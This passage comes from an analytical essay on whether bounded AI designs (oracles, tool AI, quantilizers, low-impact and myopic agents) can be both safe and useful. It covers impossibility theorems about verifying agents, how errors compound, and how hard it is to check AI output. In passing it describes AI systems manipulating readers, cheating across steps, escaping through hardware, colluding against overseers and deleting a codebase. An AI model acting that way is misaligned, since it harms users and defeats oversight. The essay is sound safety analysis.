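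Google DeepMind also expects little loss of capability from giving AI systems well-defined tasks and a fixed set of resources. It argues that curing a disease takes great expertise but rarely full autonomy. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem was a well-defined task, even though Claude did it mostly alone. Limiting the scope of a task may therefore reduce capability much less than requiring a person to approve every step.

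Some safety features improve performance, at least for a time. Written reasoning, for example, helps models solve harder problems and helps people monitor the models. If models come to reason better in a form people can't read, developers will have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning readable.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

A theorem could establish a sharp limit that no engineering would remove. Two papers from late 2026 prove results that seem to do this.

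Mattsson and colleagues study a defender and an attacker in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, a guard can protect one of two vaults, worth 3 and 1, and a thief can attack one of them. The guard's best strategy is to choose at random, protecting the richer vault three quarters of the time. The guard's expected loss is then 3/4 whichever vault the thief attacks. A thief who knows this strategy can easily calculate the best reply to a guard who plays well, which is to attack the richer vault a quarter of the time.

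In a very large game, neither side may be able to find its best strategy alone, so a more capable AI offers advice that both can read. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions can't all hold if the attacker is at least as able as the defender:

1. The AI always tells the defender enough to find the best defence.
2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't find the best attack.
3. Both sides receive the same advice and can interpret it.

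The proof works much as in the vault example. Once the attacker knows the best defence, they only need to solve a set of linear equations to find the best attack.

Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the third condition, as Anthropic does when it vets applicants for Mythos. They can also settle for less than full help. In another of the paper's games, there are four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation lets the defender win in two and the attacker win in the other two. Each side wins half the time with either no advice or full advice. But if the AI identifies the situation only when this helps the defender, the defender wins three quarters of the time. Partial advice can therefore be better for the defender than full advice or none, although in some other games no public advice helps the defender.

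This is a theorem about misuse. The AI in it has no goals of its own that could go wrong, so the result doesn't bear on whether people could control a capable agent. It also assumes pure conflict, but many questions people ask an AI involve no attacker.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider what an agent itself will do. Their agent is a language model that repeatedly requests programs for a computer to run and reads the results. They define it as unsafe if it ever requests a program that behaves like a known dangerous one, however different the code looks.

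The proof uses an agent that first runs some program p and then, if p finishes, runs the dangerous program. Anyone who could always predict whether this agent is unsafe could also predict whether p will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can predict this for every program. For similar reasons, no automatic guard can block every version of the dangerous program without also blocking something harmless. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if one of the tools can run any code the agent gives it.

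Real agents have limited time and memory, which makes the question answerable in principle. But a checker that can only test an agent's responses may have to try every state the agent can be in. For an agent that remembers ten digits, that is about ten billion states. Even when the checker can read the agent's code, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no fast method works for every agent unless P = PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is false.

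These results rule out a universal safety test, but they don't show that every useful agent is unsafe. The agent in Franco and Gershenson's proof takes two steps and needs no intelligence, so the proof doesn't establish a level of capability above which agents become unsafe. It is still possible to prove things about particular programs, as Claude did for 123 software libraries, even though no method works for all programs. A guard can also block every dangerous program if its designers accept that it will block some harmless ones. These false alarms reduce usefulness by degrees, much as false refusals from safety training do.

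The theorems do give labs a reason to build agents that are easy to check, instead of building whatever works best and looking for a proof afterwards. Checking each agent separately isn't enough, because Franco and Gershenson also find that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. This is a problem for Drexler's plan to combine specialised systems.

### How a gradual cost can become decisive

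Even if no theorem rules out an AI that is both safe and useful, a small loss of capability can act as a sharp limit when a task has a minimum standard. A rocket that reaches 95 per cent of the speed it needs for orbit falls back to Earth. A pivotal act is presumably similar, since an AI that stopped 95 per cent of reckless labs would leave the rest able to cause a catastrophe.

Competition can also magnify small differences. Suppose one system has a quality of 1 and a safer one has a quality of 0.95, and each attracts customers in proportion to its quality raised to a power k. If k is 1, the safer system gets 49 per cent of the customers. If k is 100, nearly everyone chooses the better product, and the safer system gets 0.6 per cent. Christiano's demand for near-parity makes most sense when k is high, because a safe system could survive with a much larger handicap when k is low.

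Irreversible failure has a similar effect on risk. For accidental harm, Franco and Gershenson suggest limiting the chance λ that an agent makes its first dangerous request at any given step. If the chance is exactly λ at every step, the agent gets through n steps without a dangerous request with probability

(1 − λ)ⁿ.

If the chance of failure at each step, λ, is one in 10,000, the probability of getting through 10,000 steps without a failure is 37 per cent. People can tolerate such failures if they can repair the damage, but if a single failure is final, a risk that looks negligible at each step makes disaster more likely than not over the whole run. Small improvements in safety are therefore valuable, since a tenfold reduction in λ raises the probability of avoiding failure to 90 per cent.

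A limited system's losses of usefulness compound when every step of a task depends on the ones before it. If the system is a fraction f as reliable as an unlimited system at each step, its success rate over n steps is fⁿ times the unlimited system's. Over 100 steps, a system that is 99 per cent as reliable per step succeeds 37 per cent as often, and one that is 95 per cent as reliable succeeds 0.6 per cent as often. To succeed half as often, a limited system would need to be 99.3 per cent as reliable at each step.

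The measured alignment taxes may therefore understate how much capability agents lose when they work for days, because the measurements come mostly from short, separate questions. Scores on such questions don't convert directly into reliability per step. Researchers would have to compare limited and unlimited agents on long tasks to measure that loss.

Errors compound much less if the agent can notice its mistakes. Suppose the unlimited system never fails and the limited one succeeds at 95 per cent of its steps. If the limited system can detect each failure and try again once, its reliability per step rises to 99.75 per cent, and it completes 78 per cent of 100-step tasks instead of 0.6 per cent. In mathematics, a proof checker makes this recovery possible. Recovery is harder in a negotiation, where the other side remembers the first attempt.

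A limit can also make individual steps more reliable, as it may have done for the SafeLife agents that earned more reward with a penalty than without one. This advantage compounds over many steps. A limited system that succeeds at 99 per cent of its steps would complete a 100-step task almost three times as often as an unlimited system that succeeds at 98 per cent.

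## Whether the objections are one argument

Critics raise much the same objection to every bounded design. If these objections are one argument, a reply that works for quantilizers should also work for oracles, and a proof against one design should count against the others. The table lists the main objection to each design.

| Design | Limit on | Alleged insufficiency | What goes wrong when the limit loosens | Support for the objection |
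|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | What it can output | Mostly task | Answers manipulate their readers | Intuition, from thought experiments |
| Tool AI | Whether it acts | Mostly competitive | People stop reviewing its advice, or automate carrying it out | Economic argument and market history |
| Low-impact agent | How much it changes the world | Task | Harmful side effects become worth their penalty | Intuition (small experiments found workable settings) |
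| Quantilizer | How hard it optimises | Task, and competitive because sampling is expensive | Rare disasters become up to 1/q times as likely | Theorem, but only about the worst case |
| Myopic agent | How far ahead training rewards it | Mostly competitive | The agent learns to cheat over several steps | Experiment (which also found workable horizons) |

The dangers have little in common. An oracle does harm by influencing the people who read its answers, whereas a quantilizer can cause a disaster without anyone reading its output first. Some limits also loosen gradually and others all at once. Halving a quantilizer's q only doubles its worst case, but the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls tool AI unstable because a simple loop is enough to turn a tool into an agent.

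Evidence about one design doesn't carry over to another either. The quantilizer theorem has no bearing on whether people will tire of reviewing a tool's plans, and the history of computer chess can't show what value of q is safe for a quantilizer.

### Quantilizers and short messages

In 2021, itaibn0, a user of the forum LessWrong, argued that quantilizers and low-bandwidth oracles are essentially the same. On this view, a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit in n bits. Such an optimiser is a low-bandwidth oracle whose answers people always carry out. Researchers at MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's output and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea, so itaibn0 counted quantilizers as a failure too.

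The proof allows either system a few extra bits, c, and has to show that each can match the other.

The quantilizer can match the optimiser if its base distribution comes from choosing bits at random and running them as a program. A strategy that takes n bits to write down then makes up at least 2^(−(n+c)) of the distribution, for some constant c. Let s be the best of these n-bit strategies. The strategies that score at least as well as s, which include s, make up at least that share, so a quantilizer with q = 2^(−(n+c)) never picks anything worse than s.

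In the other direction, an optimiser with slightly more than n bits can do what the quantilizer does, and may find something better. A fixed pseudorandom generator can produce a numbered list of strategies from the same distribution. About one in 2^n of them belongs to the top fraction 2^(−n), so the first 10 × 2^n entries almost certainly include one. The optimiser only has to output that strategy's number and a short instruction to carry it out. If n is 10, the list has 10,240 entries, the number takes 14 bits, and the chance that the list contains no strategy from the top fraction is about one in 22,000.

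The proof works for that base distribution, but designers who wanted a safe system wouldn't choose it. They would use one they trust, such as human actions, and then the first direction of the proof fails. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 bits to write down, but a person would carry it out only one time in a trillion. An unrestricted optimiser with 20 bits can choose it every time. A quantilizer over human actions with q = 2^(−20) chooses it at most about one time in a million.

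The second direction still holds if the recipient already has a list of human actions in which to look up the number. Without the list, the message would also have to describe how people behave, which could take an enormous number of extra bits. A commenter gave the example of people who steer a robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee about half the time. A quantilizer that picks from the best quarter of their attempts is equivalent to an imitator of people plus a superintelligence that outputs 2 bits, which the imitator uses as its random seed.

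If the base distribution were random signals to the robot's motors, nearly every attempt to make coffee would fail. If one attempt in 10³⁰ succeeded, the quantilizer would need about 100 bits of selection to succeed reliably, compared with one bit when the base distribution is human attempts.

The objections to oracles and quantilizers still share a unit, the bit, and in both designs more bits let the system move further from what people trust. A quantilizer's bits of selection, log₂(1/q), measure how much choice it has, but its power and danger depend on what it chooses among. The same is true of an oracle, since ten bits that pick from a list of approved acne creams are much safer than ten bits that run as a program.

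Two systems that perform equally well can still differ in safety. A superintelligence limited to 2 bits of output might attack the hardware and escape by another route. Sampling from a trusted model avoids this risk because it doesn't require a superintelligence. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes such sampling as the way to build a quantilizer today.

The equivalence also does not cover the other three designs. A tool can print a million-word plan, a low-impact agent can search any number of strategies, and a myopic agent can optimise a single step without limit.

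A theorem about all AI systems would unite the objections better, and *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves one. If a system is accurate and people trust it to be, people can solve some problems that it can't. These problems involve programs that consult the system about themselves, and training a new version to solve them only creates new problems. The theorem applies to both oracles and agents, but it is a worst-case result. The system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, so the theorem doesn't rule out any useful level of capability.

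### Answers that people cannot check

People mainly want advanced AI for answers they couldn't find themselves, and they may be unable to check such answers. If so, human approval is a weaker safeguard in the cases where they most need the AI. This is the most plausible strength that all five objections might share.

Yudkowsky develops the point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised version of his 2022 list. He gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who sees the full design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. He concludes that people couldn't check any AI output capable of saving the world before using it. The example is weakened by the fact that the person could build the machine and feel the air. But trying a plan out is a poor way to check it if failure would be fatal.

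Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong here and certainly overconfident. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in virtually every field of research and development.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replies in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking seems easier than generating because people think of problems whose answers happen to be easy to check. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts. A commenter answered that a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a simpler one. That works with an honest supplier, but a hostile one would look for programs that seem certain to halt but don't. Wentworth thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that someone else's is secure.

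The commenter accepted this but noted that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has found it, so people could have other AI systems look for flaws. In a contest for deceptively written code, for example, even laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks when someone showed them. Another commenter pointed out that people can fix every flaw the AI systems report and still not know that none remain.

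How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. Reviewers catch enough errors for journals to be useful, but Wentworth expects that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing a problem meant death. The checking argument is therefore strongest where the AI may be hostile and a single mistake cannot be undone, which are the cases Yudkowsky has in mind.

How easily work can be checked also depends on the subject. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) looks for checkers that are correct, easy to run and hard to fool, even for a system trained to fool them, and finds them only for proofs, program execution and the rules of games. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, contrasts easy checks, such as substituting a solution back into its equation, with checks that require a person to understand the whole argument. It holds that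 AI is most useful for tasks without an easy check, and gives research-level argument as an example. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 count against that example.

Even so, a checker can check only what it is given. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, describe a Lean version of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in which one estimate uses m + 5 derivatives where the original text uses m + 4. Similar errors occur outside mathematics. A simulation of a bridge can solve its equations perfectly after someone has entered the wrong load, and a statistics program can't detect whether someone has left out half the patients. No algorithm can always decide whether a formal statement means what its author meant, so Eigner and colleagues leave those decisions to people.

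An imperfect checker can still be valuable. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a checker whose scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality picked the answer it scored highest out of 4,096. It achieved half the improvement of a perfect checker. This result assumes that the checker seldom makes extreme errors.

The argument applies most directly to tool AI, to oracles that supply plans and to myopic agents, because all of them rely on someone to judge a proposal. It hardly applies to a provability oracle, or to an oracle that picks from a list its designers have already approved. Quantilizers and impact measures are supposed to limit a system even if nobody examines its plan.

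However, some designs that avoid the checking problem have a related one. A solution that no person would think of won't be on an approved list, and it will be too rare among human actions for a quantilizer to find. An overseer may not approve it either, just as one might not have approved AlphaGo's move 37. Because these designs get their safety from what people already know or do, they help least with problems that people understand poorly.

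This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover every bounded design. A low-impact agent with a fixed formula doesn't depend on people having thought of its plan, and a counterfactual oracle can make a forecast that no person could match, as long as a machine can score it later. The argument also leaves out work that people understand but don't have time to do.

### Flaws the objections share

The only property of Yudkowsky's scissors that matters is their sharpness. Many versions of the objection likewise treat an AI's capability as one quantity that a limit raises or lowers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead treats Aguirre's three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, as separate things that developers can limit. When an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, a sandbox, which restricts what an agent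 can affect, would have reduced the harm without making the agent any less intelligent.

Yudkowsky has a reason for treating capability as a single quantity. He thinks a fairly simple structure explains why complicated thinking machines work at all, so he expects skills to generalise, as in his example of the red and blue cars. Even if he is right, developers can separate skill from permission to act. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether the unevenness of AI's abilities is a fundamental property of AI or appears only because people compare AI with themselves. The paper also calls for new theories of advanced systems that are myopic or aren't agents, so researchers don't yet have the theory they would need to show that such designs all fail for one reason.

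Objections also often call a system useless without naming the task. A quantilizer that can make coffee may be hopeless at designing a rocket, so nobody can test the claim without knowing which task is meant. Yudkowsky does name a task, burning all the world's GPUs. Christiano disagrees that any single act has to be decisive. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He also expects large projects to consist of many smaller tasks, each with quick feedback, so no system would have to go straight from harmless practice to one enormous act.

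Naming alignment research as the task makes the discussion more concrete, but it again raises the problem of checking the AI's work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* considers AI systems that perform at least as well as the best human experts, and finds problems in evaluating their research even if they aren't actively working against people. A defender of bounded designs would have to say which parts of the research people can check, such as experiments they can repeat.

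Critics also switch between the two kinds of insufficiency. Suppose a lab shows that its oracle can secure the world's software, and a critic replies that customers will buy agents anyway. The lab then proposes a law against agents, and the critic replies that securing software won't stop someone who breaks the law. Each reply may be sound, but the first depends on a crowded market and the second depends on one reckless lab being able to determine the outcome.

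A critic who doesn't know whether to expect a fast or slow takeoff can fairly argue that a design would fail at the task in a fast one and fail against rivals in a slow one. But it is a mistake to apply the harshest standard from each case to the same future, for example by requiring a design to rescue the world single-handed within six months and also match its rivals' prices for ten years.

The last shared flaw is to assume that whatever makes a system useful also makes it dangerous, which is only sometimes true. It is true in a game from Mattsson and colleagues, where two people each search one of two places for treasure and split it if both find it. A private clue raises one searcher's expected share from a half to three quarters, but a clue that both can read leaves each with a half, because it helps the rival as much.

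Defenders of the objection can also argue more generally that a system that succeeds where all of humanity has failed must find methods nobody has tried, and that many such methods involve gathering resources or manipulating people. This is persuasive if the methods involve acting in the outside world, but a system can find a highly original proof without gaining money or influence. The assumption that success requires dangerous methods therefore needs separate support for each task, and it seems much more plausible for stopping rival labs than for predicting the shape of a protein.

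### Trusted experts and institutions

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would lead to a conclusion that everyone knows is false. A surgeon can't operate or hurt anyone without a scalpel but can do both with one, and most patients can't check the surgeon's plan. If these facts were enough to create the dilemma, no surgeon could be both safe and useful.

Critics can reply that patients don't trust a surgeon on the basis of limits alone. Patients also rely on training, licences, watchful colleagues and, above all, the fact that surgeons seldom want to harm them. Yudkowsky argues similarly in his essay for MIRI that readers couldn't guarantee a plan was safe just by studying it if whoever wrote it was as clever as they are and wanted to deceive them. The objection applies only to experts with bad or unknown motives, and researchers proposed bounded designs because they don't know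 how to give an AI good motives.

This is a strong reply, but it changes the argument, because the danger now comes from the system's motives combined with its abilities. A capable system with good motives could be useful and safe, and so could one with no motives, which is what Bengio hopes Scientist AI will be.

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace applied the test to the broader argument that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity. She replaced "AI" with "corporation" throughout and found that most of the reasoning still worked. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual can, yet people don't generally expect them to end the world. Grace accepts that corporations may differ from AI in ways that explain this, but says the argument then has to mention those differences.

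Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists several differences between the two. A corporation consists of people, who would refuse to help destroy themselves. Its managers can go to prison, it faces governments and rivals of similar strength, and it thinks no faster than its staff. It is also superhuman only at work that many people can divide among themselves. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, but a company playing Go in 2010 could have played little better than its best player. A superintelligence could think much faster than people, run perfectly cooperative copies of itself and use strategies that no person has imagined.

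These differences exempt corporations from the argument, but they don't apply equally to every bounded design. A quantilizer over human actions keeps much of the ordinary behaviour that makes companies tolerable. Separate AI systems that check one another's work could constrain each other as rivals and regulators constrain companies, unless they cooperate against the people in charge. A low-impact agent that is much faster and cleverer than its overseers has almost none of a corporation's safeguards, so the comparison with corporations does much less to weaken the objection to it.

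Wentworth argues instead that people already trust experts and institutions too much. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that most of the goods in his house have faults he would have paid to avoid, but companies have little reason to fix them because buyers don't notice them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to be disappointed in the same way, because they don't know what to look for. A commenter had the opposite experience, usually finding on closer study that popular products contained clever ideas no buyer would have had time to invent.

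Wentworth may well be right that his refrigerator has hidden faults, but it presumably still keeps his food cold. Such faults make delegation less valuable, but not useless or deadly. The dilemma follows only if the faults in an AI's work are fatal as well as hidden, either because the system is working toward that outcome or because the task allows no second attempt.
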